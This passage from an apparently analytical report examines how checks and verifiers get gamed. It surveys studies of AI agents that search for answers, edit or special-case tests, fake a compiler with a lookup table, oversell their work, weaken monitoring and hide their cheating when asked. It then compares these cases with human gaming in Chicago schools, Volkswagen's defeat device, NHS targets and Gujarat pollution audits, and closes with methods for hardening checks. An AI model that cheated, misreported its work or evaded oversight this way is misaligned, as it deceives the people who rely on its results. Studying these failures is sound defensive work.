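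With a neutral prompt, the models submitted the right flag in 41.5 percent of runs but found it by solving the challenge in only 26.1 percent. In the other 15.4 percent of runs, or 37.1 percent of successful runs, they cheated, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the flag from the test system's files. All but one of the models cheated at least once. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one that found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs.

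"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of what the models did under the neutral prompt, which placed no restrictions on the tools. Dreadnode had given the models web search, and a person with the same instructions might also have looked up the answer. The results under the other two prompts are harder to excuse, because both prohibited searching for solutions and the stricter one threatened automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating or attempted cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still got flags by cheating under the stricter prompt. The instructions made four models cheat more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

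Removing the answers doesn't necessarily stop models from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight models from Chinese developers on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, running each model three times per task. The models worked in a sealed environment with no internet access and no trace of the later fix. Nearly all of them still looked for the answer, some by searching the project's records for later versions and some by searching the rest of the computer. On two of the tasks, no model looked for the answer.

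The attempts clustered on the problems Gui calls hardest, meaning those where a model's results vary most from one run to the next. These are tasks the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Models typically tried to solve the task honestly first and began searching when they got stuck. Gui deliberately chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work. Some searches counted as attempts, such as listing the software installed on the computer, can also have innocent purposes.

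Gui believes models learned this behavior during training, in environments that accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible but untested, because Gui didn't train any models.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, made almost no attempts. The only exception was on a task that involved inspecting the installed software. Gui concludes that developers have fixed the problem in recent Claude models, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's 63 percent for the same model. The results may differ partly because the two audits counted different things. Gui counts browsing a project's full history with a routine command, or reproducing a fix from memory, as honest work. The answers were also available in Cursor's runs, whereas Gui had removed them. Whatever the reason, an owner couldn't tell from the model's name alone which result to expect.

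### Tests that a right answer can't pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that they contradict the task, in order to isolate wrong answers written to pass. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires the function to return false for 7. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes must violate the specification, and nobody has to judge whether the model cheated.

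Each task had two versions. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of one test, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks.

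Some models, including the Claude models, mostly edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that recognized the test and returned the answer needed to pass. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods than the Claude models.

These rates describe what a model does when it has no honest way to pass. Most tasks in normal work can be solved, so the same model would have less reason to cheat. GPT-5 is also the model that almost never listed the eastbound trains in the puzzles described earlier, even when it couldn't find the rule, so a model's behavior on one kind of task evidently doesn't predict its behavior on another.

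Small changes to the setup had very large effects:

| Change | Model and tasks | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, short conflicting problems | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 66% → 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 54% → 9% |
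| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 49% → 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Average of all models, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 33% → 38% |

The option to stop left the tests unchanged, so its effect suggests that GPT-5 and o3 often cheated because they had to keep submitting something. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and Zhong and colleagues don't explain why. Making the tests read-only blocked the models that relied on editing them but not those that wrote special cases. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, as expected when passing requires a particular wrong answer that the model can't see. This result doesn't show that hidden tests catch ordinary mistakes. Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

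Telling a model not to exploit the scoring does not reliably stop it. Rogero reports results from a 2025 test by METR in which a model exploited the scoring in 80 percent of runs. The rate was still 80 percent when the instructions included "Please do not cheat." It was 95 percent when they asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

### Programs that work one feature at a time

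Most of the failures in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) are somewhere between an honest mistake and a deliberate trick. *SpecBench* had coding agents build 30 complete pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which tried each feature separately. A hidden set tried the same features in combination. For example, a database has to join two tables and group results, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The specification required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

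The *reward hacking gap* is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large. For the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs had large gaps.

The clearest optimized error in any of these studies came from an agent that was asked to write a compiler. It instead wrote a program that looked up the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored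 higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table the agent had written.

Such tricks were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate, but they count it as reward hacking because the agent optimized for the visible tests.

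Whether that label is right depends on what the agent would have written without those tests. If it would have designed the database properly, the tests drew its effort away from the design, and the failures are optimized errors. If it doesn't know how to design a database of that size, the failures are honest errors that the visible tests happen to miss. The experiment doesn't show which is true, because the agents could see at least the basic tests in every condition.

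In an additional experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. The database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could apparently do better once the visible tests covered those combinations. But the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap for several other programs hardly changed. The researchers' explanation is that more tests help an agent that is capable of the work but lacks information about what the program must do. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either.

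### A low cheating rate may say little about the check

The newest comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker's front page with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

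| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But noise cannot plausibly explain the gap between the first and last rows.

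Since every model faced the same scenarios, differences in the checks can't explain it either. A shortcut that Gemini 3.8 Flash took was presumably also open to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra either didn't look for the shortcut, didn't find it, or didn't need it because it could do the task properly. So a low cheating rate tells a team about its agent, but the tests may still be easy to cheat, and the team may discover this if it switches to a cheaper model. Sealing the environment or hiding the tests removes some opportunities to cheat for every model.

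Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than optimized errors. Faisal describes it as including tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, which would be a bad decision even if the agent weren't being scored.

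A low cheating rate can also mean that the cheating went unnoticed, because whatever detects cheating is itself a check with false accepts. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in transcripts known to contain it. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks and uses a program instead of a monitor model to detect when a model takes one. This is more reliable for the planted shortcuts, though a model might take others.

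Asking a model what it did is not a reliable way to find out whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what they could do. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably mention these attempts when asked afterward, and their written reasoning often left them out too. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI presents its cheating rates as lower limits because its monitor may have missed some cases.

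A model might also behave better when it recognizes a test, so a low score on a benchmark would overestimate how well it behaves at work. But one of the models in Gui's experiment reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and took this as a reason to search for the answer, since whoever built the benchmark might have left it there.

### Whether more capable models exploit checks more often

If capability made cheating more common, checkability ratings would get steadily less reliable as models improved. The studies disagree:

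| Study | What it counts | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's audit | Successful runs that retrieved a known fix | Generally more in stronger models, except GPT models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tasks | Generally more in stronger models, but newer Claude models cheat less than an older one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller in stronger models |
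| AISI | Attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks | No clear trend |

AISI's result carries little weight on this question because it compared only five models, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The other three studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. An impossible task counts as cheated only if the program passes, which favors weak models, since a model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests favors strong models, because it includes every failure to combine features, whatever the cause, and is therefore larger for models that are worse at designing software.

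If models exploit a check mainly when they are stuck, the share of tasks that end in an optimized error is roughly

P(stuck) · P(tries to exploit the check, if stuck) · P(succeeds, if it tries)

Greater capability should lower the first of these and raise the last. Suppose three models each try to cheat on 20 percent of the tasks where they get stuck. The percentages are invented, and every submission that isn't an honest solution counts as wrong.

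| Model | Stuck | Exploits that succeed | Tasks ending in an optimized error | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 10% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Strong | 20% | 60% | 2.4% | 12% |
| Stronger | 5% | 80% | 0.8% | 16% |

Optimized errors become more common and then less common, although the models' inclination never changes. On impossible tasks, where every model is stuck, their rate would only rise, from 2 to 12 to 16 percent. The check's false-accept rate, shown in the last column, rises throughout. A rating based on the weak model would be off by a factor of eight for the stronger one, even though the stronger one submits fewer wrong answers that pass.

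People tend to give better models harder work, so the share of tasks on which a model gets stuck may not fall. Rogero describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on the standard tasks could start cheating again on harder versions. This fits Gui's observation that models start searching for the answer when their own attempts stall.

Inclination does vary, and training seems to have a lot to do with it. AISI draws this conclusion from the lack of a trend in its own results, and the experiments in which researchers trained models against flawed checks support it. Rogero also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, that tested whether o3 followed what people wanted or what the grader would reward when the two conflicted. The model favored the grader, more strongly as its training progressed.

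OpenAI's recent models show how quickly cheating rates can change. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its software tasks, so often that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. By December, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests are too different to show how much cheating declined, but the newer model is also more capable, so a more capable model doesn't have to cheat at a high rate. Still, a developer that trained one model not to cheat could release a successor that cheats more.

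The trend is clearer in how much damage each exploit does. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more elaborate ways. In several incidents in 2026, models left their test environments and took unauthorized actions on outside systems.

### Coding sessions outside benchmarks

Benchmarks reward only a pass, so they may bring out behavior that is rare when a model is working for a person. Transluce, a research organization, looked for misconduct in transcripts of real coding sessions. According to Rogero's summary, the study covered "overselling", in which a model misrepresents how well a task went, and "monitor evasion", in which it weakens a review or monitoring process. Both were common in a collection called SWE-chat, and nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

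Overselling work and weakening a review process both differ somewhat from submitting a wrong answer that passes a test. In an ordinary session, the final check is often a person who reads the model's summary and decides whether to accept the work. Overselling can lead that person to accept work they would otherwise have rejected, even if every test result is accurate. Weakening a review process makes it easier for later errors to pass, whether or not the model was trying to hide anything in particular. The study therefore shows that the problem also occurs outside benchmarks, but it doesn't give a false-accept rate for any test suite.

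User complaints are more plentiful and harder to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labeling 217 (6.0 percent) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2 percent) as tampering with tests. The largest category, overeagerness, accounts for 43.4 percent.

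Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They probably also underrepresent optimized errors. A user notices at once when an agent deletes a folder, but a wrong answer that passes every test gives them no reason to complain until something breaks.

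## Evidence from people and firms judged by a check

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society bases decisions on a number used to judge people, the more pressure there tends to be to corrupt the number, and the more the number tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. *Campbell's law* resembles Goodhart's law, but it is specifically about people with something at stake. Researchers can test it where someone later measured the truth in a way that the people being judged couldn't control.

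### Test scores in Chicago

Students in Chicago's public schools take a multiple-choice test every year. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached national norms in reading. If a school didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. From 1997, students in certain grades also needed a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

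A teacher could raise a class's test scores by changing students' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched the answers from 1993 to 2000 for two signs of this. One was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a decline the next year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as the same block of answers from much of the class, or right answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones. Either sign can have an innocent cause, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But among the classes with the oddest answers, far more had unusual score changes than this relationship predicted. They attribute the excess to cheating, which they estimate occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

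The true rate was probably higher. When the researchers took real answer sheets and corrected six answers for half the students in a class, their method flagged fewer than 60 percent of such classes. When they scattered the corrections instead of changing a block of consecutive answers, it flagged only 34 percent.

In 2002, the city retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The average citywide reading gain that year had been 14.3 points.

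| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gains (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Odd answers, ordinary gains (reading) | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Normal answers, large gains (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The second group's original gains were close to the city average, so nobody would have suspected it from its scores alone. But the retest showed that its students had made only about half the usual progress.

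Cheating increased after the new policies began, but only in low-achieving classrooms. In a classroom one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 1.1 percent. The city didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years, so the threat of replacement alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

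Cheating was also less common where it was harder. It was 65 percent less likely in classrooms with students from more than one grade, probably because the teacher would have had to work with two tests that had different answers. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50 percent more likely to cheat.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a company can sell a diesel car in the United States, the car has to meet limits on nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The measurements are precise, but every manufacturer knows the schedule in advance.

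Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, used portable equipment to measure what three diesel cars emitted on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid for the work. According to a timeline from the university's emissions center (CAFEE, 2019), the council hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

Two of the three cars in a West Virginia University (WVU) study were Volkswagens, and both met the emissions standard in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the standard on the road, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens'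 excess emissions.

Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. In September 2015, its engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars had a "defeat device", software that recognized the official test and made the pollution controls work properly only during the test.

This is a clear example of an exploitable false accept. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software only once for it to work in nearly half a million American cars. Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time. A different kind of measurement exposed them, and it was cheap by the industry's standards, with a project award that Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put at about $69,000.

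### Ambulance and hospital targets in England

Starting in 2001, the British government gave health service organizations in England ratings of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Newspapers published the ratings. In the first year, 12 hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this approach "targets and terror".

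Ambulance services in England, Wales and Scotland shared a target of reaching 75 percent of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but only England included it in a public ranking. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 3 of 32 English services met the target in the year ending in March 2001, before the ranking covered ambulances. Four years later, 26 of 31 did. In the mid-2000s, services in Wales and Scotland reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time, and Wales had lowered its target twice.

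Some of England's improvement was false. Normally, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but inspectors found that some services had a suspicious number at just under eight minutes and too few just over. Staff at about a third of the services had "corrected" the times. The inspectors estimated that these corrections had improved a service's figure by at most 6 percent. Since the figures had improved by up to 20 percent, Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the progress was real.

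That estimate covers only altered times. Each service also decided which calls counted as possibly life-threatening, and the share ranged from less than 10 percent of emergency calls to more than 50 percent. Inspectors found hard evidence of only one service reclassifying calls to meet the target, but the definitions differed so much that the services were hardly being judged by the same check.

Hospital emergency departments had a target of keeping patients' visits to four hours or less. Official figures showed the share of patients who stayed longer falling from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. In separate patient surveys, the share who said their visit had taken less than four hours rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 percent. If the patients remembered correctly, waits did get shorter, but the official figures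 made them look much shorter than they were.

Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend less predictable inspections, for much the same reason that Freivalds' test uses secret coin flips.

The most serious harm they describe occurred at a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The waiting times for new patients may have been accurate, but at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the canceled and delayed appointments.

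### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these cases isolates the effect of changing the check, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for auditors at a random half of 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

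Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent the results to the state regulator. A bad report could lead to a fine or closure. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

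Half of the plants kept this system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

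Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The colleges hadn't told the auditors this might happen, and the results had no effect on anyone's pay.

At the plants under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, were within the legal limit. Nearly three-quarters of all the readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. When the colleges re-measured, 59 percent of readings were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range.

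The table covers all the pollutants. Its figures are approximate because they are calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit when re-measured | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit according to the auditor | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Minimum share of violations reported as within the limit | 65% | 14% |

The last row uses the first two to calculate the minimum false-accept rate. Under the old system, 44.3 percent of readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5 percent as over. They must therefore have passed at least 65 percent of the violations (28.8 / 44.3). The true rate could be higher in both columns, because any readings that auditors wrongly failed would offset some of the violations they passed.

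The new rules didn't end false reporting. At plants with assigned auditors, 39 percent of the particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent when the colleges re-measured.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest firms taking part. Knowing which firm did an audit wasn't enough to know how far to trust it, much as the AI models' cheating changed with their instructions.

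Duflo and colleagues can't determine which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning pay for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They expect that some of the changes would have done little alone. Without re-measurement, for example, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe.

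About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

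This pattern matches the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an accurate report, and plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money to get below it.

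### How well Campbell's law fits

The Chicago evidence supports the first half of Campbell's law, since cheating rose when the scores began to matter and only where teachers had reason to worry. The Volkswagen case is consistent with the law but doesn't test it, because it offers no comparison between high and low stakes. In England, higher stakes led to gaming but also to faster ambulances, an effect the law leaves out.

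The Gujarat results show that the stakes alone don't determine how corrupt a number becomes. Plants under the new rules faced the same penalties as before, and accurate reports made those penalties more likely, so the plants had at least as much reason to want a false reading. But false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent because the auditors had less reason to provide them. The results also fit poorly with the second half of the law, since more accurate reports led the plants to pollute less.

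### What carries over to AI

Occasional re-measurement can deter people from making false reports because they fear punishment. Suppose a false report gains 1 point if nobody re-measures it and loses L points if someone does, while an honest report of failure gains nothing. If one report in five is re-measured, a false report gains 0.8 − 0.2L points on average, which is better than honesty only if L is less than 4. An auditor who might lose a license risks much more than the fee for one audit.

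In the usual form of RLVR, a wrong answer that gets caught receives zero reward, the same as an honest failure. If a fifth of the answers were re-checked, cheating would still get an average reward of 0.8. This may be partly why Egashira and colleagues needed an exact check so often to prevent the "python" collapse. A developer could subtract points for a proven false accept, but the model would have to encounter the penalty during training to learn from it. Chicago's teachers responded to a threat that the city never carried out. Models can also respond to threats in their instructions, but in Dreadnode's hacking challenges, such a threat didn't stop all the cheating. The people who train or use a model can fear punishment as much as anyone, and Volkswagen's engineers had to answer to the regulator for their software.

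An AI system can also search for flaws with much less effort than a person can. A second version of a test apparently made enough extra work to deter many teachers, but a model can try hundreds of variations without tiring. Rajan's attacks on programming tests, for example, cost very little. A safeguard that works because cheating is tedious may therefore fail against AI.

Teachers and models differ even more in how many attempts they get. A Chicago teacher had one chance a year to alter a test and might never learn which changes looked suspicious, while a model in training can receive thousands of verdicts a day. Jacob and Levitt detected cheating in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms, but that rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained model would exploit a similar weakness. Their method also worked best on crude cheating, and a decider that could practice against it would probably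 leave fewer signs.

The ability to coordinate could make AI either easier or harder to check than people. In Chicago, most of the cheating seems to have been done by individual teachers, since Jacob and Levitt usually found it in only one classroom in a school, according to the Chicago Reporter. In Gujarat, the plant and its auditor had to cooperate, at least tacitly, and random assignment made this harder. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the re-measurement might eventually collude with the auditors. Assigning an AI judge at random would help less if all the available judges were copies of the same model, because they could share a blind spot without communicating.

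The conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system can arise with AI in almost the same form. A company that sells an AI system can try several judges and report the results from the most lenient one, just as a plant could hire a lenient auditor. This can happen even if the AI system has no intentions. The company would lose this opportunity if someone else chose the judge.

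## Whether a measurement taken beforehand predicts the failure

The owner of a check usually has to decide how far to trust it before a capable decider has had much time to optimize against it. The easiest thing to measure at that point is the check's accuracy on a fixed set of decisions whose ground truth is known. The owner runs the check on them and counts its mistakes.

Most published error rates come from this procedure. *Checking the Checkers*, Savyasachi Gupta and Aniruddha Joshi's survey of 58 studies, concludes that such a rate is a poor predictor of how well a check will hold up during training. It matters more whether the errors are random, tied to particular questions, or triggered by something a model can put into any answer.

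Accuracy roughly predicts the outcome. In one study the survey covers, training with judges at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse, while training with judges at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy were a poor guide. Replacing a rule-based mathematics checker with xVerify, which is far more accurate, raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models but produced better models. Another check had withstood attacks that used its internal calculations to search for inputs that fool it, but a model trained against it still exploited it.

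Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed test sets understate how often a model in training will produce exploitable false accepts, but they note that nobody has measured this directly. Their evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

For the leaky MBPP tests that Zhang studied, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false accepts. But Zhang's models made the same mistakes in the same places before and after training, and a measurement taken beforehand should work well for errors like these, which don't come from exploiting the tests. Arunkumar and colleagues tried selection error as a predictor, and it helped show which checks to worry about but not how much damage they would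 do.

### What Gupta and Joshi want researchers to report

*Checking the Checkers* proposes a reporting protocol because many studies leave out details that others need to compare or reproduce their results. The table condenses the protocol and adds survey findings that explain some of its items.

| Subject | What to report | A reason |
|---|---|---|
| The check | Its exact version and settings, and separately those of the grader used for the final evaluation | Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers |
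| Its errors | False-accept and false-reject rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training, the structure of the errors, and results on deliberately misleading answers | Errors change as the model changes |
| Training | The true score next to the reward, the final version as well as the best one, and the variation between runs | Reward can rise while accuracy falls |
| Evaluation | Results for more than one family of models, for random rewards, and on benchmarks newer than the model | Random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards |
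| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards are right, as well as the labels behind them | In one run, 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were |
| Data | Audited answer keys, training examples selected by the true result, and the check's verdicts | Models can pick up cheating from a few bad examples |

The run in the fifth row used the model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. That answer was usually wrong, but most of the other answers were also wrong and didn't match it, so they correctly received no credit.

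Much of the protocol is for judging a training run afterward. An owner who has to decide beforehand can record the check's settings, measure its errors on the untrained model's output and try misleading answers on it, but can't know the error rate at the end of training.

### Fuzzing a check

*Fuzzing* a check means running it on large numbers of awkward answers to see which ones it gets wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives a procedure:

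1. Start with tasks whose right answers are known.
2. Alter the answers in ways that are likely to confuse a check, for instance by leaving them incomplete or adding a contradiction.
3. Run both the check and a stricter version of it on every answer.
4. Look at the answers that only the stricter version rejects, fix the check, and repeat with new alterations.

The experiments needed little compute and ran on a local machine without a graphics processor. The original checks, which contained deliberate bugs, accepted 83 percent of the wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and 56 percent of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none. These rates come from planted bugs and answers written to trigger them, so they don't indicate how common such bugs are in practice.

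A search that could see only the verdicts found a false accept within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials on tool calls. Two random picks would do about as well, succeeding about 98 percent of the time, if 87 percent of the available answers fooled the check, as in the fuzzing runs.

Fuzzing identified checks that a simple optimizer later exploited. Against the buggy mathematics check, the template search and the minimal trained policy both ended with a reward of about 97 percent, while only 15 to 17 percent of their answers satisfied the stricter check. Using the stricter check as the reward necessarily closed this gap, because the same check also measured correctness. Nobody has trained a language model to find out whether fuzzing results predict how badly it will exploit a check.

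An owner who fixes every false accept can end up with a check that is too strict. The project also tried three open-source tools. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers, while a tool based on the algebra program SymPy accepted none. Both accepted all 40 right answers, but the SymPy tool could read only 76 percent of the answers, compared with 90 percent for Math-Verify. The third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. That set contained no right tool calls, so a check that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

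Fuzzing therefore needs to include correct answers in unusual forms as well as wrong answers. Most of Rajan's AI-written repair tests rejected the reference patch, which shows how easily a stricter check can reject a correct answer.

### Hardening a check with a weaker attacker

Fuzzing with prepared alterations finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used AI models to look for other kinds. To test whether today's models can prepare checks for stronger ones, they had the relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna attack the checks and repair them, then tested the repaired checks against stronger models.

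They first moved the check into a separate environment that the decider couldn't alter. One copy of Luna then tried to pass each task's check without doing the task. When it succeeded, a second copy repaired the check and the first copy tried again, for up to 15 rounds. Each repaired check had to pass a review, accept solutions already known to be right, and let a new solver complete the task honestly.

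Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks three times each. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| State of the checks | Attacker knows only the task | Attacker also gets published exploits | Attacker can read the check's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
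| In a separate environment | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repairs based on what a weak attacker found also stopped many attacks by a stronger one. Without validation, the repairs would have made the checks much too strict, with honest attempts passing only 71.2 percent of the time.

The remaining 12.1 percent is concentrated in a minority of tasks. At least one attack succeeded on 18 of the 102 tasks, and about two-thirds of all attacks on those 18 succeeded. A model that trained on those 18 tasks and tried the same kind of attack would earn a reward most of the time.

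The figure for attackers who can read the code matters because most of the checks still have flaws, which are just harder to find for a decider that doesn't know the code. A model in training gets far more than three attempts and could learn about the check from its verdicts. More rounds with the same attacker may not help much against the attacks in the first column either, since their success rate had already fallen to 13.1 percent after five rounds.

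Luna also had to be able to solve the tasks honestly. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks for training agents, the success rate of attacks without extra information fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent, so a much larger share still succeeded.

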